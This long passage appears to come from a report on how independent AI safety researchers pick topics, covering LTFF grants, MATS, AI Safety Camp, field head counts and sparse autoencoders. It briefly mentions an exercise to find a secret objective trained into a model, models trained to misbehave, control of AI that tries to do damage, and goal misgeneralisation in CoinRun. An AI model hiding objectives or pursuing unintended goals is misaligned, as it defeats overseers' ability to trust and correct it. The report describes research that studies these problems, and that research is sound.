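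*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) also weakens the case for relying on the 2023 scores. It reports that features from untrained networks with random parameters look about as interpretable as features from trained ones, including under automated scoring. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Cunningham and colleagues did not include an untrained network in their comparisons. Their test with Bob and Vanessa is less vulnerable to this objection because it measured changes in the model's predictions.

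### Pragmatic interpretability

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which might guarantee that the model would not deceive people. Nanda and others at Google DeepMind have since argued for a more modest approach, *pragmatic interpretability*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) defines it as applying light tools, such as probes and steering, to specific safety problems and checking progress on measurable tasks, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on it in 2025.

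Sparse autoencoders still have a use in this approach. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so an autoencoder may help when nobody knows what to look for. In an Anthropic exercise, teams competed to discover a secret objective that the company had trained into a model, and teams with sparse autoencoders succeeded. Cunningham co-authored the paper on the exercise. One of the researchers later noted that a much simpler method, searching by meaning, had also worked well, so the exercise is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first appeared.

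The method's basic promise was still in doubt in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kind of test as Conjecture's original work, with artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Conjecture's autoencoder had done far better on Conjecture's own artificial data, so success may depend heavily on how researchers design the test.

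### What remained for independents

By spring 2024, companies were taking up the method, and the LTFF had raised its bar for grants to study networks' internal workings. It did so because other funders and employers were now interested in this work, partly thanks to its own grantees. Zhang called this a mild to moderate change, meant to encourage work on other topics. The fund had recently given Bryce Meyer $50,000 to build free interpretability software and Sviatoslav Chalnev $35,000 for research and similar tools.

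Independents could not train autoencoders on the internal activations of closed models such as Claude, and could not easily train on 8 billion examples. They could still test claims about the method on small models. Huben's Othello test needed only a small network with a known answer, and comparisons with untrained networks or simple probes can also take little compute. Such work can matter a great deal to companies deciding what their researchers should work on, though it is less likely to produce a new tool for the largest models.

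Others used grants as a route into the companies. Bilal Chughtai, who had earlier compared the representations that small networks learn for algebra, received two LTFF grants in 2023, totaling $90,544, for interpretability research with established mentors, including Nanda. Two years later, Chughtai co-authored the statement that set out Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, with Nanda and McDougall.

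## MATS and AI Safety Camp: how training programmes set topics

Many newcomers get their first research topic from a training programme. MATS trainees took part in the early work on sparse autoencoders and in Alex Turner's maze experiments. MATS and the smaller AI Safety Camp have received money from the LTFF, but they give newcomers different amounts of choice in what they study.

### How MATS works

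MATS began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and its name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors:

1. MATS selects the mentors. Each leads or shares a "stream", a group of projects on one research agenda.
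2. Applicants choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. Those who get through the first stage apply to particular streams.
3. The mentors choose their fellows.
4. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week.
5. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

Fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, and free housing and meals. A fellow who got the longest extension could therefore work for well over a year without a job, longer than most LTFF stipends lasted.

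MATS paid trainees $40 an hour in summer 2023. Former trainees then told MATS in a survey that they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have done so for nothing. MATS cut the rate to $30, which let it take about 18 more people the following winter. The survey left out people who had turned the programme down because of the pay, so it probably understates what applicants need.

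### From a mentor's agenda to a newcomer's topic

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) explains that MATS chose mentors first and then trainees who met those mentors' requirements, mainly because mentors could best judge who would contribute to their projects. Another reason was that the number of trainees MATS could afford depended partly on how much funders liked that year's mentors.

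The mentors' interests influenced applicants before the programme began. David Dalrymple, who works on proving that AI systems are safe, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability, so even those he rejected had started learning his subject. He took 30 people into a month of online training and kept 10 for the main programme.

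Mentors in 2026 differed in how much choice they gave their fellows. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction of each project and left the details to the fellows. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, planned to settle on a topic within agent foundations with each fellow by the second week. The largest group of mentors, the "megastream", began with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and they could also propose their own projects.

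The programme's short length favours empirical topics over theoretical ones. MATS acknowledges on its theory track page that theoretical work usually takes longer to produce results than empirical work. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of trainees considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety. A trainee with ten weeks and few publications has good reason to choose an experiment that will probably lead to a paper.

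MATS also drew in people who might otherwise have chosen their own topics. When that cohort started, 24% said that without MATS they would most likely have been doing alignment research on their own, with no mentor. MATS had about 60 trainees when it estimated that there were roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers, and it worried that it could steer the whole field by accident if it supported too many mentors with similar agendas.

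### Who pays for MATS

In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to MATS, then an eight-week programme, according to Bergal and colleagues. The fund also paid for much of the work that followed. In early 2024, 42 trainees asked it for money to continue their projects, and 30 got it. MATS had based one of its main assignments, a research plan, on the fund's application form.

By then MATS had other large supporters. Rocket and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and donors on the funding website Manifund, especially Tristan Hume, for making the winter 2023–24 programme possible. MATS lists its 2024 supporters as Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the LTFF, Craig Falls and several Manifund donors.

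Funders had some influence over the topics. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, wrote in a discussion of the summer 2023 programme that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other funders so that MATS could support more speculative research.

Trainees who later applied for their own grants faced similar preferences. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas.

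### How the topics changed

Conceptual research was prominent in the early MATS programme. SERI (2022) named six mentors for summer 2022, including John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger and Stuart Armstrong, all known for conceptual work. A year later, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's computations in detail. One reader worried that MATS was neglecting speculative work in favour of projects with quick, visible results. Kidd replied that MATS was mainly for research on AI built with current methods, but that it also supported more speculative agendas as a hedge and because they might lead to a new way of thinking about the problem.

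Later figures allow a rough comparison. Kidd gave the figures in the first column in a comment on the retrospective. The second column comes from MATS's account of how it chose mentors, and the third from a count of the 63 posters outside the security track in MATS (2025), *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*.

| Area | Winter 2023–24, trainees | Winter 2024–25, trainees | Summer 2025, posters |
|---|---|---|---|
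| Interpretability | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 31% | 33% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Agent foundations or "agency" | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Governance | No separate figure | 10% | 13% |

Oversight and control together replaced interpretability as the largest area. Oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and control means keeping an AI from doing damage even if it tries to.

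The row for agent foundations is misleading because the 8% covers agent foundations alone, while the later "agency" category also includes cooperation between AI systems, learning human values, and shard theory. Four of the nine agency posters in 2025 were mainly about how language models behave, including one on how well isolated models can predict each other. Others were closer to agent foundations, such as one on a mathematical theory of agents made up of smaller agents, which Su Lee worked on under Richard Ngo. The table therefore does not show that agent foundations grew after 2023, and the move away from theory probably happened mostly before then.

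### Funders, mentors or applicants?

MATS itself made the cut in interpretability. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the subject was still popular with applicants and mentors but took up too much of the programme, and they planned to move places to evaluations, oversight and control. The next winter's figures show how they did it:

| Area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Share accepted |
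|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

MATS relied on ratings from 12 outside advisers for these decisions. It generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7 out of 10, and chose among those rated between 5 and 7 partly to keep a range of topics. Five advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability and only one on agent foundations, so a shortage of interpretability experts does not explain the low acceptance rate.

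MATS had less choice of mentors in 2023, when it turned down only about two of those who offered, so the topics that summer depended more on who was willing to teach. Governance grew slowly for the same reason. MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later contacted 25 and heard back from seven more, and it had four governance mentors in summer 2024.

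Applicants do not seem to have lost interest in theory. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, covers 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, who could choose more than one track:

| Track chosen | Applicants | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 |
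| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 |

About 31% of all applicants chose theory, as did 29% of the 126 who received offers. But applicants who chose both theory and empirical research are counted under both, and some may have received offers for empirical projects. So although many applicants were open to theory, the figures don't show how many went on to do it.

Funders' influence is harder to judge. Kidd said their preferences affected which mentors MATS chose, but he did not name a mentor or topic that MATS dropped because of them. MATS's staff mostly shared those preferences, so they might have chosen similar mentors with unrestricted money.

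### Where MATS alumni went

Before the summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. MATS later reported on its website that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in the field. Neither figure separates work at companies from work at nonprofits or universities, or from independent work.

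In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a voluntary survey about their employers, publications and funding. An unsigned analysis of the answers (2026) gives no response rate, but MATS had trained several hundred people by then, so most of them probably did not reply. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond.

The survey does not give a reliable breakdown by employer either. In the text, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but in the table it is 83 to 100%. The table also lists 50 to 100% of each cohort as working at a leading AI company. Together these shares exceed 100%, so the table can be right only if many people were counted in both groups. The survey has no separate figures for universities or independent researchers.

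When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort which organisations interested them for a careers fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd thought this was largely because many trainees were working on interpretability or oversight, and some of the leading teams in those areas were at these companies. A commenter pointed out that MATS had chosen both the mentors and the trainees, so it was partly responsible for those interests.

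In that cohort, 30 of the 63 trainees then received small LTFF grants to continue their work. Independent researchers live on the same kind of funding, but these trainees used it for projects they had started under a mentor.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has much less money than MATS and depends less on senior researchers. In recent years, people have applied to lead projects they propose themselves. The organisers choose among the proposals, and participants then apply to join particular projects. Teams work online for about three months, usually for little or no pay. The work is part-time, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. Project leaders do not need to be well known, which leaves more room for unusual topics but makes expert supervision less certain.

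In its May 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund, already AI Safety Camp's most reliable funder, gave the camp $85,000 for an online and in-person programme. Oliver Habryka had first supported the camp in 2019, partly because Europeans had few chances to work on alignment together. He worried that a low-quality camp might still become the centre of the field in Europe, and that conflicts between participants could do lasting harm.

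By 2021 his main worry was a lack of mentoring. Every participant in the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or code, but he could find no comments on it from alignment researchers. Newcomers may therefore have finished a project without learning whether it was worth doing.

Habryka sent questions to some former participants and talked to others who had gone on to do promising work. Some said the camp had helped them a great deal. None reported serious harm, and all thought it had been, at worst, slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. The group was small and partly hand-picked, but their answers persuaded him that the risk was low. He still saw little improvement in the mentoring.

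In January 2024 the camp's organisers warned that the edition under way might be the last, because they were running it without funding and could not afford to do so again. Donors, some of them on Manifund, then gave enough for another edition in 2025.

### The agent that ran past the coin

One of the camp's best-known results came from a 2021 team that included Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and Lee Sharkey, who later supervised the independent work on sparse autoencoders. They studied whether training for one goal can produce an agent that capably pursues another, which had been a mostly conceptual question.

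They used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and gets a reward for touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't just memorise a route. During training the coin was always at the far right, which meant that two different goals earned exactly the same reward:

- get the coin
- reach the right-hand end of the level

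The team then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still jumped and dodged well, but it often ran past the coin and carried on to the end. The team called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent had kept its skills in the new situation but pursued the wrong goal. Falling into a pit would have been a more ordinary failure, and usually a less worrying one, because an incompetent agent can't do much.

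Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. This is an easy remedy when developers know which two goals might be confused. In a more complicated system, they may not think of the second goal until the agent pursues it.

The experiment does not show that the agent represented the end of the level as a goal or planned how to get there, since a habit of moving right would produce much the same behaviour. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the difference, as Turner's team later did with the mouse in the maze, another agent from the same project.

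The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, with David Krueger of Cambridge as a co-author. The team could train its agents without the budget of an AI company, so participants in a part-time camp could test a conceptual question by experiment, though most other questions in agent foundations are harder to test.

### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies now run similar programmes. The first group in the Anthropic Fellows Program started in 2025, with about six months of full-time funding, a computing budget and mentors from the company. It covered oversight, control, interpretability, the possible welfare of AI models, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in 2026, whose priorities included evaluations, robustness and the oversight of AI agents.

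These topics are mostly empirical, and agent foundations is not among them. A company can offer newcomers computing power and staff who know its models well, but these are less useful to a theorist. MATS still has a theory track, aimed at people with backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and similar subjects.

The two kinds of programme differ little for empirical research. The MATS megastream covers almost the same subjects as Anthropic's fellowship, and Anthropic runs the session where the stream's projects are proposed. MATS says fellows from this stream often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

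## What independents study, compared with labs and universities

John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Turner are among the best-known independents, so their careers may not be typical. Nobody seems to have published a census of independent researchers by topic. The nearest substitutes are head counts of organisations, the LTFF's list of grants, and surveys of published research.

### Head counts

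Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the field twice. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations and estimated how many people did full-time technical safety research at each, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there. His total was 277, with a range of 99 to 558.

The largest entry was a group labelled "Other", with about 80 people and a range of 15 to 150. McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months and picked out those who did not work at a listed organisation. The group included independents such as Wentworth, trainees on programmes such as MATS, and master's and PhD students. It made up 29% of his total, so independents were probably a smaller share, although he would have missed any who had not posted recently.

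McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* does not group independent researchers separately. McAleese counted 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active technical organisations and gave each organisation one subject label. Three are labelled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, Kosoy's CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Their combined 8 FTEs are 1.3% of the 604.

His entries look like this when grouped by employer:

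| Employer | FTEs | Interpretability | Language-model safety | Reinforcement learning safety | Agent foundations | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 16 university groups and academics | 131 | 17 | 42 | 29 | 0 | 43 |
| Everyone else | 383 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 290 |

The count gives each company or university group a single subject, so some of their researchers may work on agent foundations despite the zeros. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are classed as interpretability researchers because that is the company's label, yet Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including ones for control and for Claude's character. A professor who spends a fifth of the week on theory is likewise counted only under the group's main subject.

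The 2025 count also misses most independents because it lists organisations, with separate entries for only a few people. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and what that implies for AI, has an entry, but Wentworth does not. MIRI's 10 FTEs are missing from the active total because McAleese recorded its technical work as closed in 2024. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant left MIRI that year and both published theory in 2025, but the count no longer includes them.

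By a rough calculation, if there were still 80 people like those in the 2022 group and all of them worked on agent foundations, the subject's share would rise from 1.3% to 13%. The real share must be well below that unless the group has grown a great deal, since many of its members were students or trainees with other interests.

McAleese said he guessed each organisation's figure intuitively from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the true total might still be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his model to assume that each organisation had always been its present size. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed some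 missing organisations, which McAleese said he had never come across.

### What the LTFF paid individuals to study

Grants are better evidence about independents, because they record what individuals received money to do. Bergal and colleagues' list for January 2022 to April 2023 includes 86 grants to individuals or small teams for technical AI safety research, worth $3.77 million. This is roughly a third of the grants on the list. The rest went to:

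- training, study or career changes with no clear research component
- degrees, equipment, travel and events
- new organisations and training programmes
- teaching, outreach and explanatory writing
- AI governance, biosecurity and other subjects

The topics in the next table come from the fund's one-line summaries. A grant counts as unclear if its summary gives no topic or could describe either theory or experiments.

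| Topic | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | 12% | $428,000 | 11% |
| Other conceptual research | 9 | 10% | $371,000 | 10% |
| Interpretability | 16 | 19% | $1,087,000 | 29% |
| Other experiments, and tools | 19 | 22% | $663,000 | 18% |
| Unclear | 32 | 37% | $1,222,000 | 32% |

Conceptual research of both kinds accounts for at least 22% of the grants and 21% of the money. Among the 54 grants with a clear topic, the shares are 35% and 31%. If every unclear grant were for conceptual work, the share of grants would be 59%, but that is very unlikely.

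Some of the unclear grants went to theorists, or to people who became theorists. Gergely Szucs received $70,000 to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing to it, and by 2025 Arb Research listed him under Kosoy's agenda. Other grants probably paid for experiments. Max Kaufmann received $45,000 partly to work with Owain Evans, whose group studies language models. Garrett Baker's $96,000 grant is described only as funding twelve months of alignment research.

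Four large grants that the table counts as interpretability could reasonably be counted as conceptual instead. One is Turner's $220,000 grant, which was for both shard theory and interpretability. The other three, worth $224,000 together, were for studying why neural networks divide into separate parts. One of these three teams described its project as part of "selection theorems", a body of theory about the kinds of agents that training or evolution tends to produce. Moving all four grants to the conceptual rows would raise the conceptual share to 27% of grants and 33% of the money.

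Excluding grants for degrees and training also omits some theorists. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 to teach less during a PhD on embedded agency, and Viktoria Malyasova received $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before joining MATS. Another 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish their grants, which total $1.41 million, enough to noticeably change any of these shares.

Most of the agent foundations money went to two established theorists. Wentworth received $180,000 in September 2022 for a year's research on applications of natural abstractions, about five times his 2021 grant. Together with Kosoy's $100,000, that was nearly two thirds of the total. The other eight grants averaged about $18,000. Alex Altair, for example, received $8,000 to develop a framework for describing optimisation, and Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of study and research, tentatively on agent foundations.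 Most of these smaller grants were enough for only a few months, or for a longer period on a very low income.

Interpretability grants were larger, averaging about $68,000, partly because several paid for teams. One team of four received $167,480 to continue a MATS project on using a model's internal activity to detect whether it represents a statement as true. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, doubted that this approach would do much to solve alignment, but thought it might help people detect deception. Strong references from Wentworth and from Collin Burns, whose method the team was extending, made Larsen much more enthusiastic.

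Individuals could also do experiments on small budgets. Robert Kirk received $10,000 to have people evaluate different methods of aligning language models. Paul Bricman's $50,182 grant covered a year's stipend and the computing costs of a project on debates between language models.

### Theory agendas and company agendas in 2025

Arb Research's 2025 review divides the field by research agenda, so it doesn't have to give a whole company one label. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on many of the agendas.

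Eight of the review's theory agendas, including natural abstractions and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, have staffing estimates that total between 14 and 73 FTEs. The true number of people is probably towards the lower end, because the review can list the same person more than once. Demski, for instance, appears under both agent foundations and "tiling agents", the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. The agent foundations entry lists eight names and ten publications but has no estimate.

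Even 73 is below 100, the review's lowest estimate for reverse-engineering neural networks. The largest agenda is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour through training. It has more than 500 FTEs, mostly at companies.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Funders in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
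| Proofs that a safety method works given enough data and training | 5–10 | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Game theory for groups of AI systems | 10 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Tracing behaviour back to training data | 30–60 | Academic groups |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
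| Training on AI-generated data | 50–150 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, academic groups |
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 | Most of the industry |

Companies fund most of the larger empirical agendas in this table, while charities and government bodies fund much of the theory, though Google DeepMind also supports work on game theory. Academic groups appear most often as funders of interpretability and related work, such as tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Someone who wants to study agent foundations full-time therefore has few obvious employers, and so has more reason to seek a grant than someone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning.

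The estimates are rough. The reviewers are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. Some ranges are wide, such as 10 to 100 for monitoring models' written reasoning. The lists of funders are also incomplete. The entry for Kosoy's agenda leaves out the LTFF and MIRI, although both had paid her.

The reviewers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. According to the review's *Methodology*, they collected every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI, preprints that mentioned certain terms, and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. The review should therefore include an independent who posts regularly, but it probably misses a theorist who spends the year trying to find the right question and shares drafts privately. It also misses unpublished work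 at companies, so it is hard to say whether it underestimates independents or companies more.

### Research on the Forum and in preprints

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, compared alignment research across places of publication, including the Alignment Forum and a preprint server. It used unsupervised methods, in which software groups similar texts without being given the categories in advance. In May 2022, the LTFF gave Kirchner $10,000 for an AI Safety Camp project on using language models as tools for alignment research.

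*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the five clusters that the study found:

- aligning agents, mainly ones trained by reinforcement learning
- foundational work, which aims to build theoretical frameworks for alignment
- aligning tools that are not agents, including language models and interpretability research on them
- AI governance
- learning human values and stopping AI systems from acting against them

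Foundational work was thus distinct enough in 2022 for the software to separate it from the rest. The study also found that output was growing quickly and varied widely between authors, with six researchers having more than 60 items each.

But where people publish doesn't reliably show where they work. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the respondents to another 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Many of the Forum's writers had jobs. A reader of McAleese's first estimate looked up eight people who wrote top posts that year and could identify only one independent, Neel Nanda. Five of the others worked at DeepMind, MIRI, Conjecture, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Nanda studied interpretability, so treating the Forum's theory posts as typical of independents would have misrepresented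 his work.

A survey that recorded both employer and topic would be more useful. AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed people in the field, summarized the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and released the answers with a tool for filtering them. The answers could help if they include respondents' employers.

### Do independents favour theory?

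Agent foundations received 12% of the LTFF's research grants to individuals in 2022 and early 2023. That is a little over twice MIRI's share of researchers at named organisations in 2022, which McAleese estimated at 5% (10 of 197). If the unclear grants were divided between topics in the same way as the clear ones, the LTFF's share would be nearly four times MIRI's. The 12% is also about nine times the share of staff at organisations who worked on agent foundations in 2025 (1.3%), but that comparison is unfair because MIRI had stopped most of its technical work by then.

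LTFF grantees were more likely than employed researchers to work on agent foundations, but most worked on something else. The difference has probably grown since then, as MIRI's theorists lost their jobs and companies hired more people for empirical work. This is hard to check because the LTFF has published much less about its later grants.

Interpretability received 19% of the LTFF's research grants, and organisations with that label had 20% of the staff in 2025, so the same figures do not show that independents favoured it. Independents may still have taken up particular methods early, as they did with sparse autoencoders, but a count of people at one moment would not reveal who started first.

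These grants also show what one fund chose to support. Its managers often relied on MIRI researchers for references, which may have helped theorists more than other applicants. The list leaves out people who lived on savings or on money from other donors, who may have had different interests.

Head counts also don't measure how well known researchers are. McAleese found that about 80 people had written one Forum post in six months, 16 had written two and 6 had written three. Wentworth was by far the most prolific author on McAleese's chart. A few writers like him can make agent foundations look much more common among independents than it is.

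## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains the topics

LTFF grantees were somewhat more likely than employed researchers to work on agent foundations, but head counts can't explain why. The individual cases are more useful because they show who wanted the research and whether the idea or the funding came first.

| Case | Main funders | Stated reason | Known cost | Feedback from experiments | What happened |
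|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth, natural abstractions | LTFF, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evan Hubinger found the idea exciting and MIRI researchers praised the work | At least $245,000 from the LTFF | Very little | Still on the agenda in 2026, with theorems but no direct test |
| Vanessa Kosoy, learning-theoretic agenda | LTFF and MIRI, later ARIA and others | Good references, since the evaluator could not follow the mathematics | About $200,000 from the LTFF | None until other people tried small games | PhD student and head of a two-person group |
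| Alex Turner, power-seeking to steering | LTFF | High-quality work that had proved the evaluator partly wrong | Up to $456,911 from the LTFF, some of it for a team | Little for the theorems, plenty for steering | Works at Google DeepMind; prompting later outperformed steering |
| Sparse autoencoders | LTFF, Open Philanthropy, MATS | The LTFF praised the results afterwards | $83,852 from the LTFF in October 2023 | Fast and cheap | Companies took up the method, then Google DeepMind gave it lower priority |
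| MIRI's agent foundations | Open Philanthropy | Few others did such work; later, one very positive review | $14.6 million for all of MIRI, 2016 to 2020 | Almost none | The team left MIRI in 2024 |
| MATS | Open Philanthropy, LTFF and others | Partly how much funders liked that year's mentors | $316,000 from the LTFF in 2022 | Depends on the mentor | Grew to 120 fellows, most on empirical topics |
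| AI Safety Camp | LTFF, later individual donors | Few chances to collaborate in Europe, little sign of harm | $85,000 from the LTFF in 2021 | Depends on the project | Nearly closed in 2024, ran again in 2025 |

The known LTFF grants to Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner total about $900,000, less than 3% of what the fund gave away. With that share, the fund could support three of the best-known independent agendas for years.

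All three researchers had their own ideas before they received most of their funding. MIRI included a draft of Kosoy's in its 2016 submission to Open Philanthropy, Turner was studying side effects before his first grant, and Wentworth had worked on abstraction for about a year when the LTFF paid him to continue.

The cases differ most in how soon the researchers could find out they were wrong. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors were quick to test. Companies soon tried both, and within about two years comparisons with simpler methods had lowered expectations. Wentworth's and Kosoy's agendas have lasted longer, partly because nobody has yet run an experiment that could have ended them. The error that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found in Wentworth and Lorell's theory invalidated part of the mathematics, but the hypothesis about how minds form concepts could still be true.

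### Funders' preferences

The LTFF's early grant rounds are the best evidence that funders' taste shaped the topics. Alex Zhu recommended three people for deconfusion research largely because he found their directions promising, and Hubinger backed Wentworth partly on his own view of the research. If taste were the main cause, we would expect fund managers to have liked most of the research they paid for, and researchers to have changed topics when the money ran out.

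Oliver Habryka's grants don't fit this explanation well. He disagreed with most of Turner's research directions and couldn't follow the central part of Kosoy's agenda, yet he supported both. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about MIRI's research but gave millions of dollars to fund it.

The breakup of MIRI's agent foundations team tested the other prediction. When MIRI (2024) announced the split in its newsletter, a reader asked in the comments how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the others were "going to eat". Demski spent months without funding, but he and Garrabrant continued to publish theory after their MIRI salaries ended. In 2026 they formed a new team with Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they intend to continue in the spirit of the old MIRI team.

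A simple dislike of theory also does not easily explain Resolution's funding. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had doubted agent foundations in 2016. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is about eleven times what the funder gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020, and confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Agent foundations is only one of Resolution's subjects, so the grant does not show that the funder changed its mind about that subject.

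Taste probably mattered more for newcomers, who had no record to rely on. A better test would compare the topics of successful and rejected applicants, which the LTFF did not publish in its grant reports.

### Cost

A theorist needs little besides time, and most of the LTFF's agent foundations grants were much smaller than its typical interpretability grant. If cost determined what independent researchers studied, we would expect them to have taken up experiments as these became cheaper, and anyone who needed a company's largest models to have had to work there.

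The end of Turner's independent career fits this explanation, because he could steer GPT-2-XL with one graphics card but needed an employer to work on Gemini's activations. The sparse autoencoder team also chose an experiment it could run on small, free models.

Cost explains why independents rarely studied the largest models, but it doesn't explain why Wentworth, who could afford small experiments and ran a few, kept working mainly on theory. He did so because he did not think the theory was ready to test.

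Theory may also become expensive. Resolution first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and prepared to ask for at least ten times more if it could show that AI systems can explore many lines of research at once. It expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which requires a lot of computing power.

### Neglect by companies and universities

An independent researcher who wants to make a difference has good reason to study what employers ignore. Resolution justified its existence with a version of this argument, writing at its launch that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory and that safety research at AI companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

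If this explanation is right, independents should leave a subject, or take a job in it, once employers start hiring for it. Interpretability fits this prediction, since companies hired people who had started on grants and the LTFF became more selective about funding similar projects.

The explanation fits Turner's power-seeking theorems less well. He proved them as a PhD student, and a leading machine learning conference published them. Kosoy wrote one of her main papers as a master's thesis. Students could clearly do some of this mathematics at universities, at least when they could connect it to an established field such as reinforcement learning or learning theory. Sparse autoencoders were not neglected for long either, since Anthropic was already working on the same problem.

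Companies and universities neglected many subjects that might bear on AI safety, so neglect alone doesn't explain why several independent researchers chose abstraction or decision theory.

### MIRI's influence

MIRI's influence explains the choice of subject more precisely. MIRI wrote down many of the problems, ran summer programmes where newcomers met, and employed the referees whom the LTFF trusted most on agent foundations. The Alignment Forum replaced a website for agent foundations. Gillen's list of the work his new team wants to build on includes logical induction, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism. Much of this work came from MIRI or people it supported.

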